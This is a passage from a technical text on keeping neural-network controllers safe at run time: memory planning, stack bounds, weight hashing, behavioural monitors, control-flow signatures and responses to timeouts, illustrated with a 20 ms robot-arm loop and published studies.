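The cap protects the deadline, but a wrong coverage estimate can still make control worse. The loop uses the backup too often if the estimate is too pessimistic, and accepts bad commands if it is too optimistic. The controller should therefore record how often the coverage check ends the wait early. Cheng and colleagues recommend using their warnings in a similar way. If unseen patterns become frequent, developers learn that conditions have moved away from the training data and that the network may need an update.

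## Keeping memory within bounds

Memory needs its own limits and monitors, because a timeout won't catch a network that finishes in 8 ms but overwrites another program's data. The right monitor depends on the kind of fault.

### Four faults that are easy to confuse

A program runs out of memory when it needs more than the computer has free. A request for memory then fails, or the stack grows into an area that holds something else. Writing past the end of a buffer, the space set aside for a piece of data, is a separate fault that can happen even with plenty of memory free. Weights can be corrupted even when the program works correctly, because radiation, ageing, a low supply voltage or an attacker can flip bits in the stored network.

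Numerical overflow happens when the result of a calculation is too large for its number format, however much memory is available. A signed 16-bit integer can hold at most 32,767, and adding 1 to that usually gives −32,768. In the 20 ms loop, this could turn a maximum push to the right into a maximum push to the left.

| Fault | Detected by | Missed by |
|---|---|---|
| Running out of memory | Start-up check, allocation limit, stack guard | Weight checksum |
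| Writing past a buffer | Memory protection unit, guard value | Allocation limit |
| Corrupted weights | Parity, checksum, hash | Memory protection unit, because no instruction wrote to the weights |
| Numerical overflow | Overflow flag, test for invalid numbers, sometimes a range check on the command | Every monitor that only watches memory |

Engineers can often rule out integer overflow before deployment. If weights and activations are 8-bit integers, the product of a weight and an activation is at most 16,384, and a 32-bit integer can hold the sum of about 131,000 such products. Few neurons in a small controller add that many. Where overflow remains possible, saturating arithmetic holds the result at the largest permitted value instead of letting it change sign.

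Floating-point overflow produces infinity, and further calculation can turn infinity into "not a number" (NaN). Every ordering comparison with NaN is false, so a range check that rejects commands below −10 or above 10 lets it through, whereas a check that accepts only commands from −10 to 10 stops it.

### Planning the memory in advance

Memory is easier to bound than time, because caches and competing programs don't change how many bytes a result occupies. If the input has a fixed size, so does every intermediate result. The order of the layers also fixes each result's lifetime, which runs from the layer that produces it to the last layer that reads it. Before the program runs, a tool can use these sizes and lifetimes to assign every result a place in one preallocated block, called the arena.

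Suppose a three-layer network reads a 40 KB input and its layers produce 100 KB, 60 KB and 1 KB. With a separate buffer for each, the program needs 201 KB. If it reuses buffers, only the results still in use count:

| Layer running | Results in use | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Input and first result | 140 KB |
| 2 | First and second results | 160 KB |
| 3 | Second and third results | 61 KB |

The peak is 160 KB, but the results also have to fit into that space without overlapping while they are in use. *te-comp* (Ngo, 2026) describes a compiler for microcontrollers (small, cheap computers on one chip) that sorts the results by size, then puts each at the lowest address where it doesn't overlap another result in use at the same time. Here the first result takes 0–100 KB and the second 100–160 KB. The input can use 100–140 KB because the second layer starts writing there only after the first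 layer has finished reading. The third result goes at 0, and everything fits in exactly 160 KB.

For larger networks, finding the best arrangement is an NP-hard packing problem, as *MinUn* (2022) notes, so tools often use a good arrangement rather than the best one. A poor arrangement wastes memory but is just as safe, because engineers still know the total memory use before the program runs.

Reusing memory can corrupt the backup controller's input. Ngo's compiler keeps the sensor input inside the arena to avoid copying it, and in the example, the second layer overwrites it. If the network then times out and the backup reads its sensor data from the same place, it calculates a command from the network's intermediate results. Either the backup needs its own copy of the reading, or the plan has to preserve the input until the cycle ends. Preserving it raises peak memory use to 200 KB, which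 cancels nearly all of the saving.

On a set of image networks, Ngo, the compiler's own developer, reports peak memory use 27% to 83% lower than with simple sequential allocation. Part of the saving comes from layers that process each channel of an image separately and can write their output over their input. The memory total must also include the scratch space that layers use while calculating, which Ngo's planner adds to the arena.

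A fixed plan also reveals a memory shortage earlier. Ngo's compiler declares the arena as a fixed-size array, so a build for a chip with too little memory should fail before anyone installs the program. TensorFlow Lite Micro, a library for microcontrollers, compares the planned peak memory use with the arena's size when it loads the network, according to *TinySeg* (2024), so a shortage shows at start-up. A program that requests memory as it runs may first fail after days of operation.

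One reason for such late failures is fragmentation. Suppose a program fills a 100 KB heap, the area from which programs request memory while running, with blocks of 40, 20 and 40 KB, and later frees the two large ones. It now has 80 KB free, but a request for 50 KB fails because the remaining block divides the space. To prevent this, the library described in *TensorFlow Lite Micro* (David, Duke and colleagues, 2020) takes all its memory from the arena during initialisation and none afterwards. Before the first run, each type of layer has to declare the working memory it needs.

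ExecuTorch, which runs PyTorch networks on phones and embedded computers, also plans its arenas in advance. It gives an unlimited lifetime to data that must survive between runs, so that nothing overwrites them. Its core uses no heap memory and no locks, but this restriction doesn't apply to extensions or to the backends that run parts of a network on an accelerator (Nachin, Desai and colleagues, *ExecuTorch*, 2026). A designer who moves the network to an accelerator therefore has to check that backend separately.

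### Bounding the stack

The arena doesn't include the stack, where each function keeps its local variables and the address to return to. A tool can bound the stack from the program's call graph, which records which functions call which others:

depth(f) = frame(f) + maximum of depth(g) over all functions g that f calls

Here frame(f) is the stack space that function f itself needs, which the compiler can report. If the control loop needs 200 bytes, the function that runs the network 300 and its convolution routine 500, this path needs 1,000 bytes. A path from the loop to an output routine that needs 400 bytes takes only 600, so the bound is 1,000. An interrupt can arrive at the deepest point, so engineers must also add the stack needed by all interrupt routines that can be active at the same time. If two such routines, needing 150 and 100 bytes, can nest, the stack must have at least 1,250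 bytes.

The calculation fails if a function can call itself without a depth limit, or if the program chooses a function at run time through a pointer that the tool cannot resolve. Interpreters call every layer this way, so someone has to list the possible targets by hand. Code like Ngo's, which calls no external functions, avoids the problem.

### What breaks the bound

A memory plan made for one input size is no longer valid if the size can vary. If the camera delivers images twice as wide and twice as high, the intermediate results of a convolutional network need about four times the memory, so the 160 KB in the example becomes 640 KB. The designers have to plan for the largest permitted input, and the system has to shrink or reject anything larger before it reaches the network. The limit on the number of detected objects, already needed to bound the running time, also bounds the memory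 for their list.

Networks that generate a sequence need more memory with every step. A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, stores intermediate results for each earlier token in a cache. Ngo compiled a small language model with 8 layers, each of which stores two sets of 128 numbers per token. At half a byte per number, the 8 layers together need 1 KB per token. Ngo capped the cache at 96 tokens, so it needs 96 KB, or 108 KB with the scaling factors for the compressed numbers. Without the cap, a thousand tokens would need about twice the 512 KB of working memory on the automotive chip that ran the model.

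A fixed cache limits memory use but not running time, because the program can keep generating tokens after discarding old ones. Each token took about 1,150 ms on that chip, or about 57 cycles of the 20 ms loop.

### Allocation inside common inference engines

Controllers most often lose their memory bound by using a library that allocates memory during inference. Chowdhury (2021), in *RTNeural*, traces these allocations to data structures that can change size while the program runs. These structures are convenient for programmers, but common operations on them request memory, and the program sometimes has to wait for the operating system to supply it. The delay may be negligible compared with the running time of a large network, but it matters for small networks, which are the most likely choice for fast control loops.

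Ackva and Schulz (2025), in *ANIRA*, checked how often this happens in three widely used inference engines, the libraries that execute trained networks. They used a real-time sanitizer, a tool that intercepts a program's calls to system functions and reports those that could take an unpredictable time. The networks imitate a guitar effects pedal:

| Network | Parameters | Engines tested |
|---|---|---|
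| Convolutional | About 29,700 | LibTorch, TensorFlow Lite, ONNX Runtime |
| Hybrid (convolutional and recurrent) | About 11,000 | LibTorch, TensorFlow Lite, ONNX Runtime |
| Recurrent | About 1,800 | LibTorch, TensorFlow Lite |

For each of the eight combinations, the sanitizer monitored 50 consecutive runs, 400 in total. The number of violations never fell to zero in any combination. LibTorch had the most violations. It allocated and freed memory in every run and called locking functions, which can make a program wait until another one releases a shared resource. In its first run of the convolutional network, it also opened files and called a function that puts the program to sleep.

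TensorFlow Lite and ONNX Runtime made only memory calls. TensorFlow Lite made few of these calls with the convolutional and hybrid networks but many with the recurrent one, although that network is by far the smallest. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how much an engine allocates.

Violations were usually most frequent in the first few runs. Some combinations were also slow at first in separate timing tests. With LibTorch, the first nine runs of the convolutional network were significantly slower than average. A warm-up removes much of this delay but doesn't stop the later allocations. Stefani, Peroni and Turchet had earlier tested the engines and found them safe after the first run. Ackva and Schulz suggest that their results differ because they used more complex networks and a different detection method.

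Audio software has tighter deadlines than the 20 ms loop. A block of 64 samples at 48,000 samples a second lasts only 1.3 ms, so a wait for memory just long enough to cause an audible click might use only a small part of the loop's margin. But a controller may run for months, which gives memory more time to fragment, and a lock held by a stuck program can delay the controller indefinitely. The tests used engine versions from early 2024, so engineers should repeat them with the version, network and operating system they intend to use. The sanitizer also reports only calls that occur during the test.

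Ackva and Schulz's remedy is to run the engine in separate threads, so that the audio program itself never waits for memory or a lock. It plays each result later, after a fixed delay of

⌈longest inference time / block length⌉ × block length

plus any delay from mismatched block sizes or from the network itself. The brackets mean rounding up. If the network in the control loop can take up to 14 ms, the rule gives a delay of 20 ms, so every command goes out one period late. A listener may not notice a constant delay, but the robot arm would lose much of its damping.

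The library therefore also offers a timed wait, set as a fraction of the block. A setting of 0.8 with a 20 ms period gives a 16 ms timeout. The network's result then normally arrives within the same cycle, which avoids the extra delay. The engine still allocates memory in its own thread, so running it separately protects the loop's timing but does not bound the engine's memory.

### Guards while the program runs

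A memory protection unit (MPU) is hardware that checks each address the processor uses against a list of permitted regions. If the network's program tries to write to the backup controller's memory, the MPU blocks the write and interrupts the program, usually within a few clock cycles. The other guards in this section normally react only after the damage has occurred.

The MPU cannot detect an error inside a permitted region. In the 160 KB arena, the first layer's output ends where its input begins. If the layer writes a few bytes too many, it corrupts the input while still reading it, and the MPU doesn't stop this because the network is allowed to write anywhere in the arena. Many chips also have accelerators and copying units that access memory without going through the processor's MPU. These need their own protection, because otherwise a wrong address in a copying command could overwrite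 any memory the unit can reach.

A guard value is a known number placed at the end of a buffer or of the stack. If the number has changed at the next check, something has written past the end. With one check per cycle, detection can take up to 20 ms, and the program may use the damaged data before then. The check also misses a write that skips over the guard value. This can happen when a function reserves a large local array that extends beyond the end of the stack and fills only the far part. A region at the end of the stack that the MPU blocks entirely catches such writes if it is larger than the jump.

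High-water marks show how close the stack has come to its limit. At start-up, the program fills the unused stack with a fixed pattern, and it later counts how much of the pattern has survived. If 2.9 KB of a 4 KB stack has lost the pattern, the program has probably used at least that much at some point. The mark can reveal a shrinking margin, but it doesn't stop an overflow. It also shows only the deepest use observed so far, and a rare error-handling routine could need more the first time it runs.

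An allocation limit caps the heap memory a program may hold, and the allocator immediately refuses any request that would exceed it. The limit doesn't cover the stack, fixed arrays or memory that an accelerator's driver reserves. A request within the limit can still fail because of fragmentation. The program must handle refused requests, since code that assumes every request succeeds may crash or write to an invalid address. For a controller with a preallocated arena, the simplest limit after initialisation is zero, which every combination that Ackva and Schulz tested would have violated.

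Commercial tools offer several such checks together. dSPACE's *New Safety Mechanisms for MicroAutoBox II* describes a prototyping computer for vehicle control that, since a 2017 software release, has checked its heap, stack and read-only memory at start-up and during operation. The computer can put the system into a predefined state when it finds an error.

### Checking the stored weights

Parity is the simplest protection for stored data. One extra bit per word makes the number of ones even, so a single flipped bit makes it odd and the next read reveals the error. Two flips in the same word leave the number even, so the error goes undetected. Error-correcting codes add more bits so the memory can also locate and repair a limited number of flips.

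A checksum covers a whole block of weights, for example by adding them all up and comparing the sum with a stored value. If one weight rises by 64 and another falls by 64, the sum stays the same. Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, give this weakness as a reason for using a hash instead. Theirs processes the weights one byte at a time:

hᵢ = T[hᵢ₋₁ XOR xᵢ]

Here xᵢ is the next byte, XOR combines two bytes bit by bit, and T is a table that lists the numbers 0 to 255 in random order. The last h is the layer's hash. If one byte changes, h changes at that point and stays different to the end, because T never maps two numbers to the same one. The hash therefore detects every change to a single byte. If several bytes change, there is a 1 in 256 chance that a later change cancels an earlier one.

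Javaheripi and Koushanfar tested the hash against an attack that searches for the most damaging bits. The attack needed an average of 3 to 90 bit flips to reduce six image classifiers to guessing. The researchers selected one to five sensitive layers to check, and the hash detected all 50 attacks on each network. Hashing took 0.1 to 1.8 ms on a small Nvidia computer. In the 20 ms loop, a worst-case response of 14 ms leaves about 4 ms before the backup starts at about 18 ms. Checking the hash before sending the command could take 1.8 ms, almost half of that time. *AccHashtag* (Javaheripi, Chang and Koushanfar, 2022) describes a later version that calculates the hash on a reprogrammable chip while the network runs.

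Checking only the sensitive layers leaves flips elsewhere undetected. Javaheripi and Koushanfar left random flips out of their study because earlier work had found them mostly harmless. That finding is plausible for their 8-bit integer weights, where a flip changes a weight by at most half its range. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit floating-point weight, however, can turn 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸.

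A program can check all the weights without lengthening any cycle much by checking a small part of them in each cycle. Checking 5.6 KB per cycle covers the spacecraft controller's 280 KB of weights every second. A flipped bit could then affect up to about 50 commands before the program detects it.

Checking weights as the accelerator loads them removes this delay. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, store the check bits in the least significant bits of weights that hardly affect the result, so the scheme needs no extra memory. In a simulated chip design, their checker detected every single-bit flip, added 0.41% to the chip's area and never stalled the accelerator. They assume that errors hit only the protected layers and leave the check bits intact. Radiation can also cause errors in the unprotected layers and the check bits, so a designer would have to test the scheme with errors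 there too.

### Watching the network's behaviour

Weight checks also raise an alarm for flips that make no difference to the output. In a satellite, where restoring the network may be costly, Sateesan and Dushku (2026), in *TERMon*, consider this too sensitive. Their monitor looks for the effects of corruption instead. For each run it calculates eight numbers:

- the mean and standard deviation of the input
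- the mean activation and the share of zeros after the first convolutional layer
- the largest activation in the first fully connected layer
- the highest class probability, its lead over the second highest, and the entropy of the output, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread

Like a box monitor, it flags a run if any number leaves its normal range, which it learns for each predicted class from 50,000 runs of the intact network. Sateesan and Dushku set the ranges to flag about 1% of normal runs, and tested the monitor on a small classifier of animals and vehicles with 32-bit floating-point weights:

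| Condition | Runs flagged |
|---|---|
| Intact network, ordinary images | 1.03% |
| Flipped weight bits, accuracy unchanged | 1.0–1.1% |
| Flipped weight bits, accuracy 49.6 to 73.7 percentage points lower | 66.5–100%, average 88.1% |
| Photographs of house numbers | 13.6% |
| Images altered by a strong adversarial attack (PGD) | 16.1% |
| Images altered by a simpler adversarial attack (FGSM) | 1.3% |

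The two adversarial rows count only images that fooled the classifier. Except for the harmful flips, the monitor missed most of the problems a designer would want it to catch. It flagged 76.2% of images with severely altered contrast, a change that directly affects one of the eight numbers, but it cannot replace a check for unfamiliar inputs.

The average of 88.1% comes from ten harmful cases that are not independent. Sateesan and Dushku flipped random bits cumulatively in three copies of the network and measured each copy after 1, 10, 50, 100, 200 and 500 flips. Five of the ten harmful cases come from one copy, which had already lost 72.7 points after ten flips. The experiment also covers only one architecture. With 8-bit integer weights, even 500 random flips did little harm, which supports Javaheripi and Koushanfar's assumption for that format. With 8-bit floating-point weights, the monitor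 flagged every run of the five harmful cases, but all five contained weights that had become "not a number", which a much simpler test would have found.

To reduce false alarms, the monitor acts only when it has flagged at least two of the last three runs. It detects even the least visible harmful case within twelve runs with at least 99% probability. Twelve runs of the 20 ms loop take 240 ms, which is longer than one full swing of the robot arm. A healthy network would still cause a false alarm every minute or two. Requiring four flags in six runs would reduce this to about one every 51 hours, but it would also lower the chance of detection within twelve runs to 93.6%. These calculations assume that the runs are independent, but consecutive camera images are not. Sateesan and Dushku call for tests on recorded sequences.

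The decision takes two clock cycles, about 15 nanoseconds at the chip's highest speed, but this excludes calculating the eight numbers, which the prototype does in software. Three of them require class probabilities, which a network that outputs a steering angle doesn't produce. A designer could replace those three numbers with the command's size and its change since the last cycle, then learn the ranges again. Separate ranges for each class may not be necessary, since a single set for all classes detected the same 88.1% of runs with harmful flips.

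## Checking that the program runs in the right order

A network can finish on time, stay within its memory and use undamaged weights, yet still produce a wrong command because the program skipped a step. Program flow, or control flow, is the order in which a program runs its instructions. AUTOSAR defines a control-flow error as one or more instructions that run in the wrong order or do not run at all. A flipped bit in the register that holds the next instruction's address can cause such an error, as can a mistake in synchronising two tasks.

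### A skipped layer

Suppose the 8 ms network has four layers that take 2 ms each, and each layer writes its results to its own buffer. In one cycle, a fault makes the program jump from the end of layer 2 to the start of layer 4. Layer 4 reads layer 3's buffer, which still holds the results from the previous cycle, so it calculates that cycle's command again.

The command is ready at 6 ms. The watchdog receives its signal in time, and deadline supervision with a 5 ms minimum and a 16 ms maximum detects no fault. A range check also passes the command, because the same value was acceptable 20 ms earlier.

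Repeating a command once has little effect on the robot arm. But if the program has stored a wrong address for layer 3's code, it may skip the layer in every cycle and send the same command indefinitely. If that command is a constant push to the left, it slows the arm as it moves right and speeds it up on the way back, so it doesn't damp the arm's swing.

### Checkpoints and permitted transitions

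AUTOSAR's logical supervision detects the missing layer. Programmers give the Watchdog Manager a graph of the permitted transitions between checkpoints. For the example, the graph is a single line from the start of the cycle through layers 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the sending of the command. Each time the program reports a checkpoint, the Manager does the following:

1. If no sequence is in progress, it checks that the checkpoint is a permitted starting point.
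2. If a sequence is in progress and has been correct so far, it checks that the graph contains a transition from the last checkpoint to the new one.
3. If the sequence already contains an error, it keeps the result as incorrect.

With a checkpoint at the start of each layer, the program reports layer 4 directly after layer 2, at 4 ms, and the graph contains no such transition. Without the third rule, the next step, from layer 4 to sending the command, would cancel the error because the graph permits that step.

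The backup's command could now reach the actuators by 7 ms, after 2 ms of computing and 1 ms of switching. However, the Manager changes the program's official status and starts a reaction only when its periodic function runs. If that function runs every 10 ms, the stale command may go out at 6 ms, before the Manager reacts. A controller therefore also needs its own check immediately before it sends the command.

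Logical supervision checks the order of execution only when the program reaches a checkpoint. If the network hangs in layer 3, the program never reaches the next checkpoint, so there is no wrong transition to detect and only a timeout detects the failure.

A program that runs its network through a library cannot have checkpoints between the layers. Code generators that write a separate C function for each layer, like those used for timing analysis, could insert a checkpoint in every layer.

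Each supervised unit can run on only one core, so if the layers run on several cores, the developers have to split them into several units and connect these in a larger graph. When an error occurs in this graph, the Manager attributes it to the unit that reported the unexpected checkpoint. If one core skips layer 3 and another then starts layer 4, the Manager attributes the error to the second core's unit. That unit ran correctly, so restarting it alone would not help.

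### Signatures

A signature condenses the whole sequence into one number. The program sets the number to zero at the start of the cycle, updates it in every layer, and compares it with the expected value at the end. For example, layer i could apply the rule

s ← 5s + i

After layers 1, 2, 3 and 4, s has passed through 1, 7 and 38 and reached 194. Other sequences give other results:

| Layers executed | Final signature |
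|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 194 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 39 |
| 1, 3, 2, 4 | 214 |
| 1, 2, 2, 4 | 189 |

Multiplying by 5 makes the signature depend on the order of the layers. If the program only added the layer numbers, the swapped sequence in the third row would give the same total as the correct one. With a one-byte signature, an arbitrary wrong sequence still has about a 1 in 256 chance of producing the expected value. A four-byte signature reduces this to about 1 in 4 billion.

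Where the program updates the signature matters more than the formula it uses. Suppose the main program updates the signature after each layer's function returns. If layer 3 can't find its input and returns an error after a few microseconds, a program that ignores the error still updates the signature, and the result is still 194. The update should be inside the layer's function, after the last calculation, so that the program reaches it only if it has done the calculations.

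The program must also clear the signature after each comparison. Otherwise, if the sending step runs before the network has started, it finds the 194 left over from the previous cycle and sends the old command.

Labelling the data guards against the same mistake more directly. Widmann (2017), in *Überwachung des Kontroll- und Datenflusses bei der Programmausführung*, proposed hardware that stores a time step with every value and checks it in every operation. If an instruction needs the current reading and the one before it, their time steps must differ by exactly 1. A difference of 2 means the program has lost a reading. His example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s whose poorly synchronised software mixed old and new treatment settings. The machine caused six known serious accidents, some fatal. In the control loop, passing a cycle number from the reading through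 each layer to the command would do much the same without special hardware.

### Straight lines, loops and exits

A network with fixed layers suits this kind of check because its program flow hardly branches. There is only one correct sequence, so the monitor needs to store only one expected value. The check also adds little computation. Twenty layers need twenty signature updates, each with one multiplication and one addition, whereas even the small spacecraft controller performs 69,888 multiplications to compute each command.

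A loop inside a layer can be monitored in more or less detail. AUTOSAR illustrates this with a short loop that compares two lists of numbers. The detailed graph has seven checkpoints, including one for each branch inside the loop, and the coarse graph has three, with a single checkpoint for the entire loop. The detailed graph can detect a wrong jump inside the loop but needs more configuration and many more reports. Neither graph limits the number of repetitions, so a layer with 256 neurons could stop after 200 without making a forbidden transition. Comparing the loop counter with 256 at the end of the layer detects this error and adds almost no computation.

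Early exits create a more serious problem. If the network may stop after layer 2 when it is confident enough, the graph needs a transition from layer 2 to the sending step, so a fault that skips layers 3 and 4 looks exactly like a legitimate early exit. Widmann distinguishes a control-flow error, in which the program leaves the permitted paths, from a control-flow anomaly, in which it takes the wrong permitted path. To detect an anomaly, the monitor also needs the branch condition. Here it could read the network's confidence and recalculate whether the exit was justified.

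Each exit also adds a valid signature. In the example, the early exit ends with 7 and the full network with 194. A network that can skip any combination of ten layers has 1,024 valid sequences. Programmers can avoid a long list of signatures by adding a correction wherever paths meet. The early exit adds 187 to its 7, so both paths continue with 194.

Werner's master's thesis, *Control-Flow Integrity* (Graz University of Technology, 2014), used such corrections to protect smart cards against attackers who force a processor to skip instructions. His hardware calculates the signature from the instructions themselves, and a modified compiler inserts as few corrections as possible. The hardware added 4.6% to the processor core. One encryption program ran 8% slower and needed 4.5% more memory, while another ran 2.5% slower but needed 55.7% more. Werner expected the method to be most efficient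 in programs with few branches, so it should suit fixed networks.

Just-in-time compilation can invalidate the graph. The compiler may merge two layers into one routine to save memory accesses, which leaves no place for a checkpoint between them. It may also produce different code when the input size changes. The graph therefore has to come from the same compilation as the code, and the system must not recompile while the loop is running.

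### What a signature check detects on a processor

In Cosimi, Sini and colleagues (2023), in *Novel Control Flow Checking Implementations for Automotive Software*, researchers from Politecnico di Torino, the University of Pisa and Huawei tested a finer check on the software of a car's steering lock. They divided the program into basic blocks, as timing analysis does, and gave each block one bit in an identifier. On entering a block, the program checks that the previous block is a permitted predecessor:

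error if (identifier of previous block) AND NOT (mask of permitted predecessors) ≠ 0

For the four-layer network, the identifiers would be 0001, 0010, 0100 and 1000. Only layer 3 may run immediately before layer 4, so layer 4's mask is 0100. If the program skips layer 3, the stored identifier is still layer 2's 0010. NOT 0100 is 1011, and 0010 AND 1011 is 0010, which is not zero.

In each of 1,000 simulated runs, Cosimi and colleagues flipped one bit of the register that holds the next instruction's address, which made the program jump anywhere from a few instructions to tens of kilobytes away. The program-flow check detected 230 of the 1,000 faults. The researchers classified 36 of the faults as causing a wrong result and the other 964 as timing errors. The check detected 11 of the 36.

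They consider this coverage low for a steering lock, which could cause an accident if it engaged while the car was moving. The coverage is probably low partly because this kind of check examines only the transitions between blocks. It misses a jump that skips instructions but stays within a block, because the program still goes on to a permitted successor. Other methods update the signature after every statement and can detect such jumps, but they slow the program down more. Checkpoints between whole layers are much coarser than basic blocks and would presumably miss even more of these faults.

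Cosimi and colleagues' second design moves the check into a dedicated hardware unit. This takes some of the checking off the processor and separates the monitor from the program, which runs on less trusted cores. The unit also contains a timer similar to a windowed watchdog, because a sequence check alone generally misses faults that only slow the program. The design needs one bit per block, so a typical automotive program with about 200 blocks requires 25 eight-bit units, while a network with 20 layers would need three. They left measuring the hardware's detection rate to future work.

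### Following an accelerator's instructions

When a network runs on an accelerator, the main processor usually starts the job and later receives a message that it has finished. If the accelerator skips layer 3, the processor still passes its checkpoints in the right order, so the check for skipped layers has to be inside the accelerator.

Baum, Seznayov and colleagues (2022), in *Layer control unit instruction addressing safety mechanism in an artificial neural network*, describe such a check in a patent assigned to the Israeli chip company Hailo. The chip has layer control units that each run a small built-in program. The compiler knows in advance which instructions each unit should execute, so it stores reference values alongside the program. The patent claims three checks:

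- The unit counts the instructions it executes and compares the total with the reference when the program ends.
- It calculates a checksum over the executed instructions and compares it at the end.
- At a chosen count, it compares the current instruction with the one that should be there.

Suppose a faulty address makes the unit execute instruction 7 twice and skip instruction 8. The first check misses the error because the number of instructions executed is still right. The second check will almost certainly detect it because the checksum will differ from the expected value. The third check detects it immediately if the compiler chose the eighth position, but misses it if the compiler chose any other position and the program continues normally from instruction 9.

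The first two checks run only when the unit reaches the end of its program, so if a fault traps it in an endless loop, a layer timer has to stop the unit. All three checks suit fixed networks because the number and order of instructions do not depend on the input. Baum and colleagues give no detection rates for the mechanisms they claim.

### Petri nets and learned sequences

Many accelerators are circuits that move data with counters and small state machines rather than instructions, so an instruction checksum can't monitor them. Tanaka, Uezono and colleagues (2025), in *In-Situ Hardware Error Detection*, developed two ways to monitor the program flow of these circuits.

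The first method uses Petri nets, diagrams that describe which events may follow which. A net consists of places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which stand for events. A transition can fire only if each place leading into it contains a token. When it fires, it removes one token from each of those places and puts one in each place that follows. In a net for loading weights, the events could be the start of processing, permission to load and the loading itself. If loading occurs before permission, its transition lacks a token it needs, and the monitor raises an error.

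The researchers wrote the nets by hand from the circuit's specification. A correctly written net raises no alarm during fault-free operation, but it can detect only violations of the rules it includes.

The second method derives the permitted sequences from a fault-free simulation. The designers record the values of selected control signals in every clock cycle, combine each cycle's values into a state, and list every pair of consecutive states. In operation, any pair missing from the list is treated as an error. This method requires less knowledge of the circuit, but a rare legitimate pair that never occurred in the simulation would cause a false alarm.

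Tanaka and colleagues tested both methods on simulations of four circuits: the first convolutional layer of LeNet-5, a filter that blurs images, an encryption unit, and a router that passes data between parts of a chip. In one set of tests, they injected 187,900 faults by flipping bits in the control registers. In another, they injected 90,000 faults by disturbing the control signals from neighbouring circuits. The table gives the results for the Petri nets. The percentages refer to faults that led to a wrong output or an abnormal end, and the delays are averages in clock cycles.

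| Circuit | Normal run | Flipped registers: detected | Delay | Disturbed inputs: detected | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layer | 20,521 cycles | 99.5% | 107.6 | 99.9% | 2.5 |
| Image blur | 8,676 cycles | 88.0% | 53.4 | 96.3% | 102.1 |
| Encryption | 432 cycles | 95.3% | 3.8 | 99.9% | 1.0 |
| Router | 2,798 cycles | 95.4% | 7.8 | 47.8% | 152.9 |

When a register flipped in the convolutional layer, the nets detected the error after about 0.5% of the normal run time on average, early enough to discard the result before the next layer used it. The delays exclude errors that appeared only as a missing or wrong final event, because their detection time depends on how long the monitor waits for the run to end. In the encryption unit, 12% of the errors from flipped registers were of this kind.

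The router was much harder to monitor. Its sequence of events depends on the traffic from its neighbours, so many wrong sequences resemble permitted ones. Neural networks whose path through the layers depends on the input could be similarly hard to monitor.

All 14 nets for the convolutional layer added about 9% to the circuit's area. A selection that added only 1% detected 93.7% of the errors from flipped registers and 99.9% of those from disturbed inputs. Duplicating the control registers and comparing the copies adds about 2% and detects every error from a single flipped register, but none from a disturbed input, because both copies receive the same wrong signal. Combining the duplicates with the smallest selection of nets would therefore cover both kinds of fault and add roughly 3% to the area.

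With learned sequences, the choice of signals mattered more than their number. Monitoring all 79 bits of the convolutional layer's main control outputs added 29.3% to the area and detected only 46.4% of the errors from flipped registers. Monitoring 29 bits selected from the registers added 6.4% and detected 91.8%. For disturbed inputs, the detection rates were 96% or higher, but almost all of this came from checking whether the circuit had stopped in the right final state. For the encryption unit, learned sequences added 1.0% to the area and detected every error from flipped registers, a better result than with the nets.

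These rates apply only to faults in the control logic, because the researchers did not flip bits in the weights or the multipliers. They also built the monitors for a single layer with a fixed input size, and assumed that engineers would reprogram the monitoring circuit for each configuration. A network with 20 different layers would need up to 20 sets of rules, and the accelerator would have to switch between them at the right moment.

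### A watchdog that exists only in simulation

A monitor has to be present in the finished system. In *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger for Belle II* (2026), Sotiropoulos, Neu and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology examined a network used at the Belle II particle detector. It is part of the trigger, the electronics that select, within 4.4 microseconds, which collisions to record. The network runs on a reprogrammable chip close enough to the collisions for radiation to flip its bits. The data pass through preprocessing, the network, postprocessing and an output unit in 1.846 microseconds.

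The design has a watchdog for deadlocks inside the network stage and a checker for the format of the final output, but both are active only in simulation. The deployed trigger also has no redundant modules or other fault tolerance.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues simulated 1,442,840 bit flips across the design's 211,245 signals. The watchdog detected deadlocks only in the network stage, the one stage it covers. When another stage stopped, the failure appeared later, as a malformed output or as a simulation that did not finish in time.

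The researchers then reanalysed the records of the same runs, this time checking the connections between stages. Data normally cross each connection about every 125 nanoseconds, so they counted a connection as deadlocked if it carried no data for more than 2 microseconds. With faults spread over the entire design, the average time to detect a failure fell from 110.4 to 44.1 microseconds. The difference is about the time of 36 passes through the trigger. With faults only in the preprocessing stage, the detection time fell by as much as 78.7%. With faults only in the output unit, it did not change, because no monitored connection comes after that unit.

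A connection can stop carrying data because of a fault in a later stage. When postprocessing stops, it accepts no more data, so the network's output freezes too. In one series, 33% of the runs with faults only in postprocessing appeared as deadlocks at the network's output. Engineers who relied on this evidence would harden the network instead of postprocessing.

To keep the simulations short, the researchers injected a fault every 1.846 microseconds on average. This rate is several orders of magnitude higher than the rate at the detector, so the times cannot be used to predict how often the trigger fails in service. The researchers propose building the connection monitors as a separate circuit beside the trigger, which would not delay it, and expect that a reset after a deadlock would usually restore normal operation. They have not yet tested this in hardware.

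### The right order and the wrong command

A program-flow check can pass while the network's command is dangerously wrong. If a flipped bit corrupts a weight, or the input image is unlike anything in the training data, the four-layer network still executes layers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the signature is still 194. Hailo's instruction checksum would also match, since it covers the instructions and not the numbers they process. The patent therefore lists separate mechanisms for stored weights and intermediate results. Detecting an unfamiliar image requires a monitor of the input or of the network's activations.

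## What the system does after a timeout

When the network's timeout expires at 16 ms, the actuators still need a command by 20 ms. If the program only logs the event, the plant behaves as it would without a monitor, so the designers have to decide in advance what command the actuators will receive. Even for systems proved to meet their deadlines, *Real-Time scheduling* (2015) recommends that software stay in a consistent state after a missed deadline so that it can continue in a degraded mode.

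### Hold, zero, restart, stop or hand over

The simplest response is to hold the last command. On a long, even bend, a car needs almost the same steering angle in the next 20 ms as in the last. On the robot arm, however, a push that brakes a swing soon starts to drive it if the command is held.

Sending zero lets the arm swing undamped, which is harmless for a while because the motor adds no energy, but a pole balanced on end would fall over. Zero also doesn't always mean "do nothing". For example, a steering angle of zero makes a car go straight in the middle of a bend.

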